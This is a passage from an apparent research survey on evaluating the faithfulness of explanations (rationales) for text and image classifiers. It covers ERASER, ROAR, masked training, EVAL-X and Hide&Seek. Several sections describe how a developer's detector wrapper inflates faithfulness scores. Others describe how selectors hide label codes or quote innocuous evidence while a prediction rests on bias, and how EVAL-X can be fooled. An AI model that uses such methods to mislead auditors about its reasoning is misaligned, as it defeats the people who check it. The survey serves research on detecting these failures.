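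The scores fell short of the limit mainly because the detector made errors. For example, if it classifies a rationale as a remainder, the wrapper returns 0 instead of 1. On BoolQ with LIME, the detector was 99.8% accurate, and the two scores added up to 1.00 after rounding. On Movies, its accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 93.7%. The wrapper also raised scores on Evidence Inference, MultiRC and FEVER. On MultiRC and FEVER, it sometimes lowered the classifier's F1, by at most 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some complete texts as fragments.

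Some of the reported figures look like copying errors. The results for random words are identical on Movies and BoolQ, and those for attention are identical on Evidence Inference and FEVER. The evidence that the attack works doesn't depend on these entries, since LIME and integrated gradients also gained at least 0.44 in comprehensiveness on both Movies and BoolQ.

### What follows for ERASER's metrics

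The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia and colleagues accept that every metric is incomplete, but argue that improving a benchmark score should at least require real progress. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for instance, required advances in computer vision. By contrast, a detector can bring ERASER's faithfulness scores close to their maximum without improving a single explanation. The scores are therefore unsafe for ranking models whose developers can optimise for them.

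The attack doesn't show that ordinary models' scores are wrong. Without the wrapper, comprehensiveness on Movies was 0.38 for LIME and 0.01 for random words, a plausible difference. An ordinary classifier also has no detector that adjusts its confidence to suit the test. The evidence that its scores may be misleading comes from the experiments on how models respond to missing pixels and words.

A developer could also inflate scores unintentionally. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that models could learn strategies that score well on faithfulness metrics without being robustly faithful, especially if training optimises for those metrics along with others.

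Minor changes to the metrics would not stop the wrapper from raising scores. Sun counts how often removing or keeping the important tokens changes the prediction, instead of measuring confidence. But the wrapper also changes the prediction when it detects a remainder, and preserves it when it detects a rationale. Testing several rationale lengths, as in AOPC, would make detection harder, but a developer could train the detector on all of those lengths.

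Comparing each score with that of random words, using a separate wrapper for each, removes some of the benefit. On Movies, LIME's lead over random words fell from 0.37 without the wrappers to 0.17 with them, but attention's lead rose from 0.17 to 0.24.

### Retraining on erased inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in the training and test images with an average colour. They then trained a classifier from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy fell further than it did after removing random pixels, the method had found informative pixels. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five classifiers each time.

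Without retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work, because removing the pixels they ranked highest quickly lowered accuracy. With retraining, all three did no better than random removal, and usually did worse. Two methods that combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image did much better than random removal.

The wrapper doesn't work against ROAR because the evaluator doesn't use the submitted model's confidence on fragments. However, the test no longer measures the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too.

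The ROAR paper's test on artificial data shows how the features a model uses can differ from those needed to predict the label. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. The 12 uninformative features were removed first, which the paper considered the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and the paper took this as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held until only the four informative features were left. But all 16 features also shared a source of random noise, so the original linear model could use the 12 uninformative features to cancel noise in the other four. If it did, removing them would have harmed that model. ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could predict the label without them, but not whether the original model relied on them.

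Redundant evidence causes another problem. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful explanation will highlight that word. But if the word is removed and the model is retrained, it can learn the label from "liked", so accuracy stays high and the explanation looks unfaithful. Their version of ROAR for text, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model and recalculates the importance scores before masking the next 10%, so the second round should find "liked".

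Each score is a percentage, where 0 means no better than random masking. The ranking of methods depended on the task and the model. For an LSTM on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, attention scored 36.5% and integrated gradients scored −13.9%. For RoBERTa on the same data, integrated gradients were the best method tested, at 56.7%.

The pattern of removed words can also leak the label. Suppose a method highlights "bad" as evidence for the label in negative reviews but not in positive ones. Masking the highlighted words removes "bad" only from the negative reviews. A model retrained on the masked reviews can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

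ROAR scores can still improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance scores for images before running the test. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't add any to the importance scores. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74.

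The likely reason is that blurred scores select solid patches instead of scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained classifier was 71.0% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28.2% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring pixels can supply the information lost with a single pixel, but not with a whole wing. The experiments used only images, but contiguous rationales might have a similar advantage over scattered words in text.

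### Training on randomly masked text

Another remedy is to train the original model on fragments as well as complete texts, so that fragments are no longer unfamiliar at test time. For each training text, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. They call this counterfactual training. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When they removed random words from test texts, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the method of removal hardly mattered any more.

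Faithfulness scores changed considerably. The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT models trained in the usual way and with masked copies.

| Dataset | LIME: usual training | LIME: masked copies | Integrated gradients: usual training | Integrated gradients: masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
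| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Most scores fell, but LIME stayed ahead of integrated gradients on every dataset. This suggests that strange inputs inflate the scores more than they distort the ranking of these two methods.

Hase and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the removal of an artefact. They argue that it is easier to find fragments that push confidence to 0 or 1 in an ordinary model. On SNLI, trying many random selections and keeping the best gave a sufficiency of −0.02 for an ordinary model, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on masked copies (lower is better). But masked training may also change what the model relies on. A model that often has to classify a review without its clearest phrase may learn to use the weaker evidence too. Removing that phrase would then affect the prediction less, and the lower comprehensiveness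 would reflect a real change in the model.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extend the method to any amount of masking. They leave half the texts in each training batch complete and mask between 0% and 100% of the tokens in each of the others. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, although a few runs on artificial reasoning tasks failed to train properly. With every token masked, ordinary models did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class, while the new models matched it.

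They also test whether erased texts are still unusual for the model by statistically comparing its internal vectors for these texts with its vectors for randomly masked ones. With masked training, the erased texts passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Passing means that the test found no sign that the texts were unusual, which doesn't prove that they were typical.

Unlike ROAR, masked training lets the evaluator test the same model that people will use. It also makes the test fairer and deletion-based explanations more meaningful, because the model has learned to handle gaps. But it doesn't prevent a developer from cheating. The wrapper still works, because a detector can tell a tenth of a review from a whole one even when the classifier is familiar with both. Hsia and colleagues also found ways to get high scores on EVAL-X, a metric that uses a separate model trained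 on randomly masked text.

In *F-Fidelity* (2024), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues combine masked training with smaller deletions. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed limit. During the test, they remove a random part of the rationale, never exceeding the same limit. If the limit is 10% of a 100-token text and the rationale has 40 tokens, the test removes at most 10 of them at a time.

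Zheng and colleagues tested their metric, F-Fidelity, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the scores from a good explanation method, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The ordinary deletion test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. But F-Fidelity, too, evaluates a modified copy of the model.

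### Erasure tests for language models

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for deletion tests, and still use them to compare explanations of language models. The main evidence for faithfulness in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) is a test that deletes whole sentences from the input to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The proposed method won all 40 comparisons on mathematics problems.

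Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show how much such results can depend on the way words are removed. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. They either deleted the remaining tokens or replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that pointed to a label. They call the second method retrieval infill. They compared each rationale with 50 random selections of the same size and reported its win rate, the share of those selections it beat.

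In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the probability to 0.72, and this rationale beats 92% of random selections. Filling the gaps to make "gorgeous a seductive an" lowers the probability to 0.61, and the rationale then beats 68% of random selections. The infilled text is hardly more natural than the text with words deleted.

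The gap was sometimes much larger. For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. On IMDB reviews, the same model's win rate was higher with infill (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). Qwen 2.5 had a win rate of about 77% on e-SNLI with both methods, which is stronger evidence of faithfulness. Rewording the prompt could also change the win rate. For GPT-2 on film-review sentences, attention's win rate was 72.7% with one prompt and 43.4% with another.

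With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method had a win rate below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty count as worse than random. Three of the 18 were above 48%, which is better described as no different from random. Most of the failures involved gradient scores, which often favoured function words at the start of a sentence.

Basu and Chakraborty also applied both approaches to the reasoning steps that language models write before an answer. They counted an ERASER comprehensiveness score above 0.5 as a pass, and required a win rate of at least 55% to pass their own test. The two tests of comprehensiveness gave different results in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those only ERASER's result was a pass. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.86 for comprehensiveness on film-review sentences, but its rationales beat only 20% of random selections. The comparison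 is a little unfair, because ERASER has no pass mark and DeYoung and colleagues included random baselines themselves, but it does show that a high raw score means little without a random baseline.

Language models also bring problems that small classifiers rarely had. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that deletion tests are unreliable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. A model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text, and so keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses it is removed. It may also refuse to answer because the damaged text looks odd. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) likewise notes that models can write plausible text from memory after the sentences that supposedly led to it are removed.

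Herrewijnen and colleagues concede, however, that if the answer stays the same without the words identified as important in an explanation, the explanation may be wrong. The test can't distinguish a wrong explanation from redundant evidence elsewhere in the text.

The main disagreement is over which model to test. Basu and Chakraborty object that fine-tuning, as in F-Fidelity, shows how a model would behave if it understood damaged inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know about the model in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite position, that a masking test is valid only if the model was trained on masked contexts, and makes such training a design requirement. Developers can train a model this way, but an outside auditor who can only send text to a finished model cannot. The auditor can still compare several ways of removing words and check each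 result against random selections, but cannot rule out a hidden detector.

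## What a selector can hide from the reader

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the rationale, but the selector reads the whole text. The selector can therefore work out the label first and then choose words that lead the predictor to the same label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this a "predict-select-predict" chain. When this happens, the label is decided before the words are selected, and the reasons for it may lie in words the reader is not shown.

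### One pixel that names the digit

The plainest demonstration uses images. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together and fixes in advance how many features (input elements such as pixels or words) the selector may keep. They trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let it keep one pixel per image. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

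A single pixel of ink could belong to almost any digit, so the information must have come from the pixel's position. If the selector recognises a 7, it can keep a pixel in a position it reserves for 7s, and the predictor then needs to learn only which positions stand for which digits. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) reports the same behaviour in another method, VIBI, which reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image.

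Jethani and colleagues prove that the usual training objective favours such codes. Like Lei et al.'s objective, it rewards accurate predictions and penalises each selected feature. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, a model can get the best possible score without ever selecting more than one feature.

With two classes, the selector can pass the label to the predictor through a very simple code. It keeps the first word of every positive beer review and nothing from a negative one. The predictor outputs "positive" if it receives a word and "negative" if it doesn't. If the classes are equally common, the average rationale is half a word long. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" might support an equally accurate prediction, but it is six words long, so the code scores better under an objective that penalizes length.

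The proof for more classes works by counting masks. An input with D features has D + 1 masks that keep at most one feature, so up to D + 1 classes can each have their own mask. Longer rationales can encode finer distinctions. A review of 145 words has 1 + 145 + 10,440 = 10,586 masks that keep at most two words, so the choice of at most two words could encode a rating between 0 and 1 to four decimal places. A further lemma uses this count to extend the argument to uncertain labels, because each mask can represent a different set of class probabilities.

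The usual constraints on rationales don't prevent a selector from hiding a code in its selection. If it must keep one unbroken span of 14 words from a 145-word review, it can still choose among 132 starting points. If the software closes the gaps between the selected words, their positions are lost, but the choice of words can still carry a code.

However, the lemma describes the best possible score, which training may never reach. INVASE, another jointly trained method, penalises each selected feature, but on MNIST it selected nearly the same pixels for every digit. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimisation.

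### The feature that decides which others matter

A selector can also leave out a feature that the prediction depends on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. If its level is abnormal, a scan of the heart may be the best guide to the patient's risk of dying, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin level and show the predictor only the relevant image. The predictor can then tell from the type of image whether the level was abnormal, so troponin affects every prediction without appearing in any rationale.

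A second lemma shows that this omission scores better under the objective whenever each case relies on a different set of features. Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features. The sign of the eleventh feature determined which of the others affected the label, so a correct rationale always had to include it. L2X included it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. In theory, optimizing the objective would always leave it out. It was sometimes included partly because training was incomplete and partly because L2X could select more features than it needed.

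*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines both problems. A selector has label leakage if knowing that this selector made the choice changes the probability of the label beyond what the selected values indicate. Feature leakage is the corresponding problem for features the selector left out, such as the troponin level. In the two-class code, the first word of a review gives almost no information about the rating, but anyone who knows how the selector works can infer the rating from the fact that it kept a word.

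### Deciding on one word and showing another

A code based on position looks odd to a reader, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case in which the rationale looks reasonable. In their invented example, a model wrongly classifies the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative because "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews in its training data. But the selector has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid citing a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so it picks "disappointed" instead.

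The selector can make "disappointed" as reliable a sign of a negative review as its own classification. Suppose that only 60% of the reviews containing the word are negative, because some contain "not disappointed". If the selector passes the word on only when it has already classified a review as negative, and 90% of those classifications are correct, then 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives the word are negative.

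Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. A developer who saw the rationale would conclude that the model had made an innocent mistake by relying too heavily on "disappointed", and would miss the prejudice about Iran. The rationale would also score well on agreement with human annotators. Editing words outside the rationale can expose the problem. In the example, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive, although "disappointed" is still in the text.

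Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real masks carry information about the label by training a separate network to guess a model's prediction from its mask alone, without any words. The table shows this network's accuracy on four of their six datasets. A dash means training failed.

| Source of masks | SST | AG News | IMDB | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
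| Lei et al. | 59.7% | 41.4% | 69.1% | 33.5% |
| HardKuma | 62.8% | 42.4% | – | – |
| FRESH | 52.2% | 35.4% | 54.2% | 38.9% |

Most of the masks did carry some information, but random guessing is a lenient baseline, because a mask has one entry per token and so also reveals the length of the text, which may differ between classes. A second experiment predicted the model's decision from the rationale's length and its numbers of capital letters, commas, full stops and similar characters, with the same counts for the full text as a better baseline. On AG News, the full text gave 41.4%, Lei et al.'s rationales 46.8%, HardKuma's 47.7% and FRESH's 43.3%, so selection made these superficial features somewhat more informative. Jacovi and Goldberg note that neither experiment proves that the predictors used such signals.

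Their remedy, "predict-select-verify", reverses the order. The predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then searches for words that lead the same predictor to the same answer, and the program checks that they do. The predictor also trains on randomly highlighted texts so that it can handle fragments. Selection can't lower accuracy, because the prediction comes first, and the rationale is presented only as support for a decision already made.

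This makes the explanation less misleading but not more complete. The predictor could still classify the review as negative because of "Iran", and the selector could still show "disappointed", which would pass the check. The reader would know only that the word supports the decision, not whether it caused it. FRESH would lose its main guarantee if it adopted this order, because words outside the rationale could again affect the prediction directly.

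### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector can learn a code by accident, even from unbiased data in which the words it uses for the code have no connection to the label.

Suppose that every beer review contains a full stop, so full stops carry no information about the rating. Early in training, the selector happens to keep a full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of the reviews in which the predictor receives a full stop are positive, so the predictor learns to treat it as a weak sign of a positive review. Keeping full stops in positive reviews now lowers the error, so the selector does it more often, which makes the sign stronger. In the data, P(positive | full stop) = P(positive), but after selection, P(positive | full stop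 selected) > P(positive). In a real example that Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, a model of Lei et al.'s type correctly predicted a positive rating for a beer's appearance from a single full stop.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used reviews of beer aroma. They trained a selector only to meet targets for length and continuity, with no reward for accurate predictions, so it kept an essentially arbitrary 10% of each text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the predictor trained on them had learned meaningless patterns.

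The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. The selector never learned from the labels, so it couldn't have learned to signal them. The 95% accuracy also didn't carry over to the validation reviews. Fourteen words are often enough to identify a particular review, so the predictor may have memorised the answers. The full-text predictor's 58% may be low partly because it had never trained on fragments. The experiment does show that a predictor can fit its training data very well with rationales that explain nothing. Once training accuracy is high, further training does little to improve the selector's rationales.

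A more direct test uses an attacker, a third network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. This is easy if the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, since negative reviews contain full stops too, but harder if it relies on real praise, which negative reviews often lack. The attacker had a high success rate against Lei et al.'s model on all three beer datasets. But a review that criticises a beer's appearance may praise its taste, so some successful attacks probably used real praise for another aspect of the beer.

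The remedy, called A2I, also uses the attacker. The predictor trains on both the selector's and the attacker's selections, and must give every class the same probability when it receives the attacker's words. The attacker then learns to find new weaknesses, and the two steps alternate. With this training, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. This was expected, since the extra training directly trains the predictor to produce that result.

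Real evidence could suffer too, because the attacker may select genuine praise from a mixed review. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this would weaken the predictor. If the selector finds a piece of positive evidence in a share P₁ of positive reviews, and the attacker finds it in a share P₂ of negative ones, the predictor's probability for "positive" settles at

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

For praise found in 90% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, this is 0.875. The lowest value is 0.75, when P₁ = P₂. The formula also gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review. A meaningless code can therefore still be useful after the correction, but it is less rewarding than evidence found mainly in one class, which favors selecting the evidence.

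The table shows how A2I changed the agreement between Lei et al.'s model and human annotators, measured by token F1 in per cent.

| Share of text selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| About 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
| About 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

Agreement also rose on three sets of hotel reviews, with the largest gain for service, from 33.5 to 47.1. Liu and colleagues then added A2I to FR, a stronger method in which the selector and predictor share part of their network. A2I helped in all 12 settings, by 0.2 to 6.9 points. With BERT in place of a small recurrent network, A2I raised FR's F1 for appearance from 26.4 to 33.6. Both figures are far below the 50.8 that FR reached with the smaller network, so a more capable model did not select better rationales here.

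All the text experiments used a single random starting point. Liu and colleagues consider this sufficient because the gains appeared in so many settings. But HardKuma's agreement with people on beer reviews varied so widely between starting points that an individual gain of a few points is weak evidence of improvement.

### Whether separate training protects FRESH

The selector in FRESH takes importance scores from a support model and never learns from the predictor's errors. Without that feedback, the two parts can't strengthen an accidental code together. The lemmas of Jethani and colleagues don't apply to FRESH because they assume a joint objective. A2I would also do little for FRESH, because a better predictor would not change the selection.

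But the predictor can still learn a code already present in the rationales. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to the retraining test ROAR. FRESH's last step is similar to ROAR because it trains a predictor on the selected text and the true labels.

Such a code can come from the importance scores. Gradient methods, LIME and many others score each word by its effect on one particular class, usually the predicted one. In the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", the scores will tend to favour "thin" if the support model predicts "negative" and "superb" if it predicts "positive". The selected word then reveals the support model's prediction, and FRESH's predictor only has to repeat it.

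*Don't be fooled* (2023) measured this kind of leakage in seven methods that explain one class at a time. When the methods explained the true label, a few top-ranked features could predict it better than the complete input. Real evidence can't do that on average, although errors in the evaluation model may explain part of the excess. Two methods designed to account for the probabilities of all classes at once generally showed no excess. FRESH doesn't have the true label of a new text, so its rationales can leak only the support model's prediction. Attention scores aren't tied to a class, but the support model learned them while learning to predict the labels, so they may carry some of the same information.

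The dominant-selector problem fully applies to FRESH. If the support model responds to "Iran" but its attention falls on "disappointed", the rationale will contain "disappointed". The risk is greatest in the version of FRESH whose tagging model also learns from human highlights, because this training creates the incentive in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. The number of selected words can also reflect how strongly the support model responded if all the texts share one budget, whereas with a fixed share of each text it depends only on the text's length.

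### EVAL-X and REAL-X: training on random masks

A selector's code works only if the predictor has learned it, so Jethani and colleagues propose checking rationales with an independent model, EVAL-X. For each training example, they randomly keep or hide each feature with equal probability, and EVAL-X learns to predict the label from what remains. Because the masks are random, they contain no information about the label. With enough data and a flexible enough network, EVAL-X learns the true probability of the label given any set of feature values.

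The evaluator then receives the selector's rationales. If it does much worse with them than the model's own predictor does, the predictor was probably relying on a code. On MNIST, a model that received every pixel was 97.8% accurate. The selectors' results were as follows:

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
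| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X did little better than chance at identifying which of ten digits was shown. The paper's remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and trains its selector to find the smallest set of features from which this predictor can identify the label. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code from them. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimisation method but trains the two parts jointly. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X suggests that training the predictor separately made the difference.

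REAL-X also selected the deciding feature every time on the three artificial datasets. But it selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its choices on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29.

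EVAL-X is less reliable for short rationales. The random masks it is trained on keep about 72 words of a 145-word text, give or take six, and almost never as few as 14. EVAL-X therefore has to extrapolate to score a 10% rationale. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of the 11 artificial features, and the results were close. But random masks of only 11 features cover every subset many times, so this comparison didn't test extrapolation. Varying the share of hidden words, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar do, would cover short rationales better.

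Another limitation of REAL-X, according to *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, is that its selector finds the features that matter to its own randomly trained predictor, not those that matter to another model a user wants to explain.

Both ideas could be applied to FRESH. EVAL-X needs only the finished rationales, so an evaluator could run it on FRESH's and compare its accuracy with that of FRESH's predictor. To follow REAL-X, a developer would train FRESH's predictor on randomly masked texts instead of selected ones. This would prevent the predictor from learning what the selector's choices signal. The predictor would probably lose some accuracy, because it would have to handle every kind of fragment, not just the kind it receives in use.

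### Rationales that pass EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues, who inflated ERASER's scores with a wrapper, also found two ways to defeat EVAL-X. In both, an ordinary BERT classifier first predicts the label from the full text. A program then builds a rationale from that label alone, so the rationale doesn't explain how the classifier reached its prediction. They counted EVAL-X as detecting the encoded label if its accuracy was more than 10% below the classifier's.

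The first method measures how often each word appears in training texts of each class. For a review predicted to be positive, it selects the words most typical of positive reviews compared with negative ones. On film reviews, where the classifier was 92.5% accurate, EVAL-X's accuracy rose as the rationale got longer.

| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

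From ten words upwards, the encoding escaped detection. Ten words is a very short rationale for a film review.

The second method searches the review for a word that makes the evaluator, EVAL-X, output the desired label. With access to EVAL-X, one word is enough to match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without access, a developer can train several imitations of EVAL-X on the same public data and let them vote. With four imitations, one word gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 84%, compared with 89% for the model being tested. With ten words, the accuracy fell to 80% and the test detected the encoding, but from 50 words upwards the encoding passed again.

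Unlike the single pixels of L2X, these rationales contain real evidence. "Superb" suggests a positive review, so EVAL-X is right to predict one from it. The rationale is deceptive because the selector chose the word after the decision, as in the example of "Iran" and "disappointed". EVAL-X can detect arbitrary codes but not a biased choice of real evidence. The definition of label leakage covers both. If a selector shows "superb" only after predicting "positive", knowing this makes a positive label more likely than the word alone would.

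The same weakness affects REAL-X, whose selector is trained to find words that make a predictor of the same kind as EVAL-X predict the label. It also affects FRESH, where class-specific scores favour words that back the support model's prediction. If a FRESH model passes EVAL-X, that is evidence against a code based on word positions, but not against selective quotation.

### Hide&Seek: replacing words instead of removing them

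In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) try to keep joint training but remove the means of signalling. In most earlier methods, the predictor can detect which features are missing because the program sets them to zero. Hide&Seek fills each gap with a value drawn at random from the data, so that the predictor can't easily distinguish real values from replacements.

A selector can omit a feature that the prediction depends on. Suppose a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. Temperature matters every day, but only by whether it is below 20°C. If the selector hides the temperature only on warm days, the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. The predictions then stay the same, and the rationales are shorter.

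Ellinson and colleagues prove that some such scheme always scores higher than the correct selection under the usual objective. Unlike Jethani and colleagues' lemmas, the result doesn't require a limited number of classes or different features in each case. A selector can hide the deciding feature at least as often as that feature's value falls in its most common range. If the feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, that is half the time. The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't establish that training will find it.

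In practice, INVASE found the deciding feature about 51% of the time on three artificial datasets of the type used to test REAL-X. The other columns show each method's typical run time and the share of relevant features it found on the three datasets.

| Method | Deciding feature found | Relevant features found | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 99%, 97%, 98% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 98%, 88%, 91% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
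| INVASE | about 51% | 90%, 83%, 90% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| L2X | about 58% | 44%, 53%, 53% | 3 seconds |

When Ellinson and colleagues corrected only the cases where INVASE had omitted the deciding feature, the share of relevant features it found rose to at least 99.8% on all three datasets, so leakage explained its whole shortfall.

Hide&Seek is fast because its mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so gradients pass through them. If m is the mask value for a feature, x its real value and x̂ the random replacement, the predictor receives

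z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂

Features with a mask value above 0.5 count as selected. The penalty on the mask grows with the square of the training time, so the model first learns to predict well and later learns to select fewer features.

The paper states that leakage is impossible if the mask consists of exact zeros and ones and the replacements come from the distribution of the missing features given the selected ones. The completed inputs would then follow the same distribution as real data, so the predictor couldn't tell which values were replacements. The working version meets neither condition, because its masks are fractional and it draws each replacement without considering the other features. Ellinson and colleagues argue that this is still hard to exploit, because the predictor would have to learn which combinations of values are unnatural. Even when all the features were strongly correlated,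 Hide&Seek found the deciding one more than 99.4% of the time.

The guarantee can fail even when both conditions hold, because the proof assumes a fixed set of selected features, whereas a selector chooses the set after reading the input. Suppose that half of all beer reviews mention a bottle and half a can, regardless of the rating. The selector keeps "bottle" only in positive reviews and "can" only in negative ones, and the program replaces any dropped word with one of the two at random. A positive review that mentions a bottle keeps the word, and one that mentions a can gets "bottle" half the time. The predictor therefore receives "bottle" in 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones. Both words are as common as in real reviews, so the inputs look natural, but a word unrelated to the rating now predicts it with 75% accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues mention the selector's dependence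 on the input when they discuss another way of drawing replacements, but not as a problem for this guarantee.

Random replacement makes a code noisier and less rewarding, which may be enough in practice. Results on more realistic data were mixed. With real credit-card records and artificial labels, Hide&Seek selected features more accurately than INVASE and REAL-X on the three tasks with a deciding feature. On one of the tasks without such a feature, Hide&Seek's F1 was 67, compared with 100 for INVASE.

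Ellinson and colleagues did not test Hide&Seek on text, where replacements are harder to disguise. Filling the gaps around "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" with words drawn separately would produce nonsense, and a predictor could easily learn to recognise the one fluent phrase. A language model could fill the gaps more naturally, but its additions might include praise or criticism. FRESH already has a mask of exact zeros and ones, so it meets the first condition, and its predictor could train on texts with the gaps filled in. That would make the positions of the selected words harder to use as a signal, but the support model could still base its decision on one word and pass a different one to the predictor.

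## Language models that quote their own evidence

A language model can answer a question about a text and then, on request, copy out words or passages as justification for its answer. This is called an extractive self-explanation. It requires no importance scores or special training, and it works even when users can interact with the model only through text. The selection is also hard from the start, meaning that each word is either included or left out.

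A language model that quotes its evidence generates the rationale as text, so the quoted words may not appear in the input. A program has to find them in the original and decide what to do with any that aren't there. Unlike in a select-then-predict model, the answer isn't guaranteed to depend only on the rationale, because the model has read the whole text.

### Matching quotes to the input

Numbering the input sentences and asking the model for sentence numbers avoids the matching problem, but the rationale then consists of whole sentences. A list of single words is more precise, but if a word appears twice, the list doesn't show which occurrence the model selected.

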